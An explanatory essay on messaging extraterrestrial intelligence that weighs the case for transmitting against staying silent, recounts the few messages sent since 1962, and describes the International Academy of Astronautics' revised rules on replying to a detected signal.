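The Russian radio engineer Alexander Zaitsev wanted to send messages to end what he called the Great Silence. In *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, he describes the aim as telling our neighbours that they are not alone. If every civilisation listens and none transmits, nobody will hear anything. Universe Today's *A Brief-ish History of METI. Part II* calls this problem the SETI paradox, and raises the possibility that a species could condemn itself to extinction by isolating itself. Another argument holds that the younger civilisation should transmit first, because older ones may have given up radio.

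The reasoning about cooperation with distant civilisations applies here too. Our decision to send messages or stay silent is evidence that any civilisations that think as we do have made the same decision. But this is a reason to send only if we would be glad to hear from them and for them to hear from us.

According to Brin, in *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, all the critics of sending messages strongly support more money for listening, which could bring much of the same knowledge without revealing where we are. Waiting also keeps open the option of sending a message, which can't be recalled once sent. People would have to keep transmitting for at least a century to talk to stars within 50 light years, so a delay of a few decades to build better telescopes and choose better targets would make little difference.

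The case for silence doesn't extend to switching off radio altogether. Radar helps astronomers find asteroids that might hit Earth, and armies and airlines depend on radio. Haqq-Misra and colleagues make the reasonable working assumption that these benefits far outweigh any danger from aliens who might overhear.

### Practice and rules in 2026

People have sent few messages, and most were symbolic. In 1962 a radar station in Crimea sent the Morse code for "Lenin", "USSR" and the Russian word for "peace" towards Venus, mainly to test its equipment. The Arecibo message of 1974 had 1,679 bits, lasted less than three minutes and was aimed at a star cluster about 21,000 light years away. *Colloquium* (2026), a history of radio astronomy at Arecibo, describes it as more a demonstration than an attempt to communicate.

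Later senders chose closer stars. According to Universe Today's *A Brief-ish History of METI. Part IV*, two Japanese astronomers sent pictures of life on Earth to Altair, 16.7 light years away, in 1983. A reply could have arrived by 2017. A more recent message should reach the planet GJ 273 b in 2029, and Caballero puts the earliest possible reply in 2041.

The main rules come from the International Academy of Astronautics, a non-governmental organisation. Its first set, from 1989, dealt with what scientists should do after they detect a signal. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group revised them. The wording on replies was the hardest part. A 2024 draft was stricter than the previous rules, an August 2025 draft offered softer alternatives, and a September 2025 draft said plainly that nobody should reply until international consultations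 had taken place. The rules are voluntary, and the group decided against asking institutions to sign them.

The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), dated 1 June, keeps the strict wording, telling scientists not to reply to a confirmed detection before consultations through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies. It leaves the procedure for those consultations to a separate agreement. A footnote adds that the declaration does not address messages sent before any detection, the only kind anyone has sent so far.

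Those who want to transmit can therefore do so without breaking these rules, and Haqq-Misra and colleagues think a complete ban would be impossible to enforce. They expect wealthy individuals or companies to decide on large projects. Even if most of them are cautious, one may still transmit. If twenty groups could each afford a powerful transmitter, and each independently had a 10% chance of deciding to send a message, the chance that at least one would do so is about 88%.
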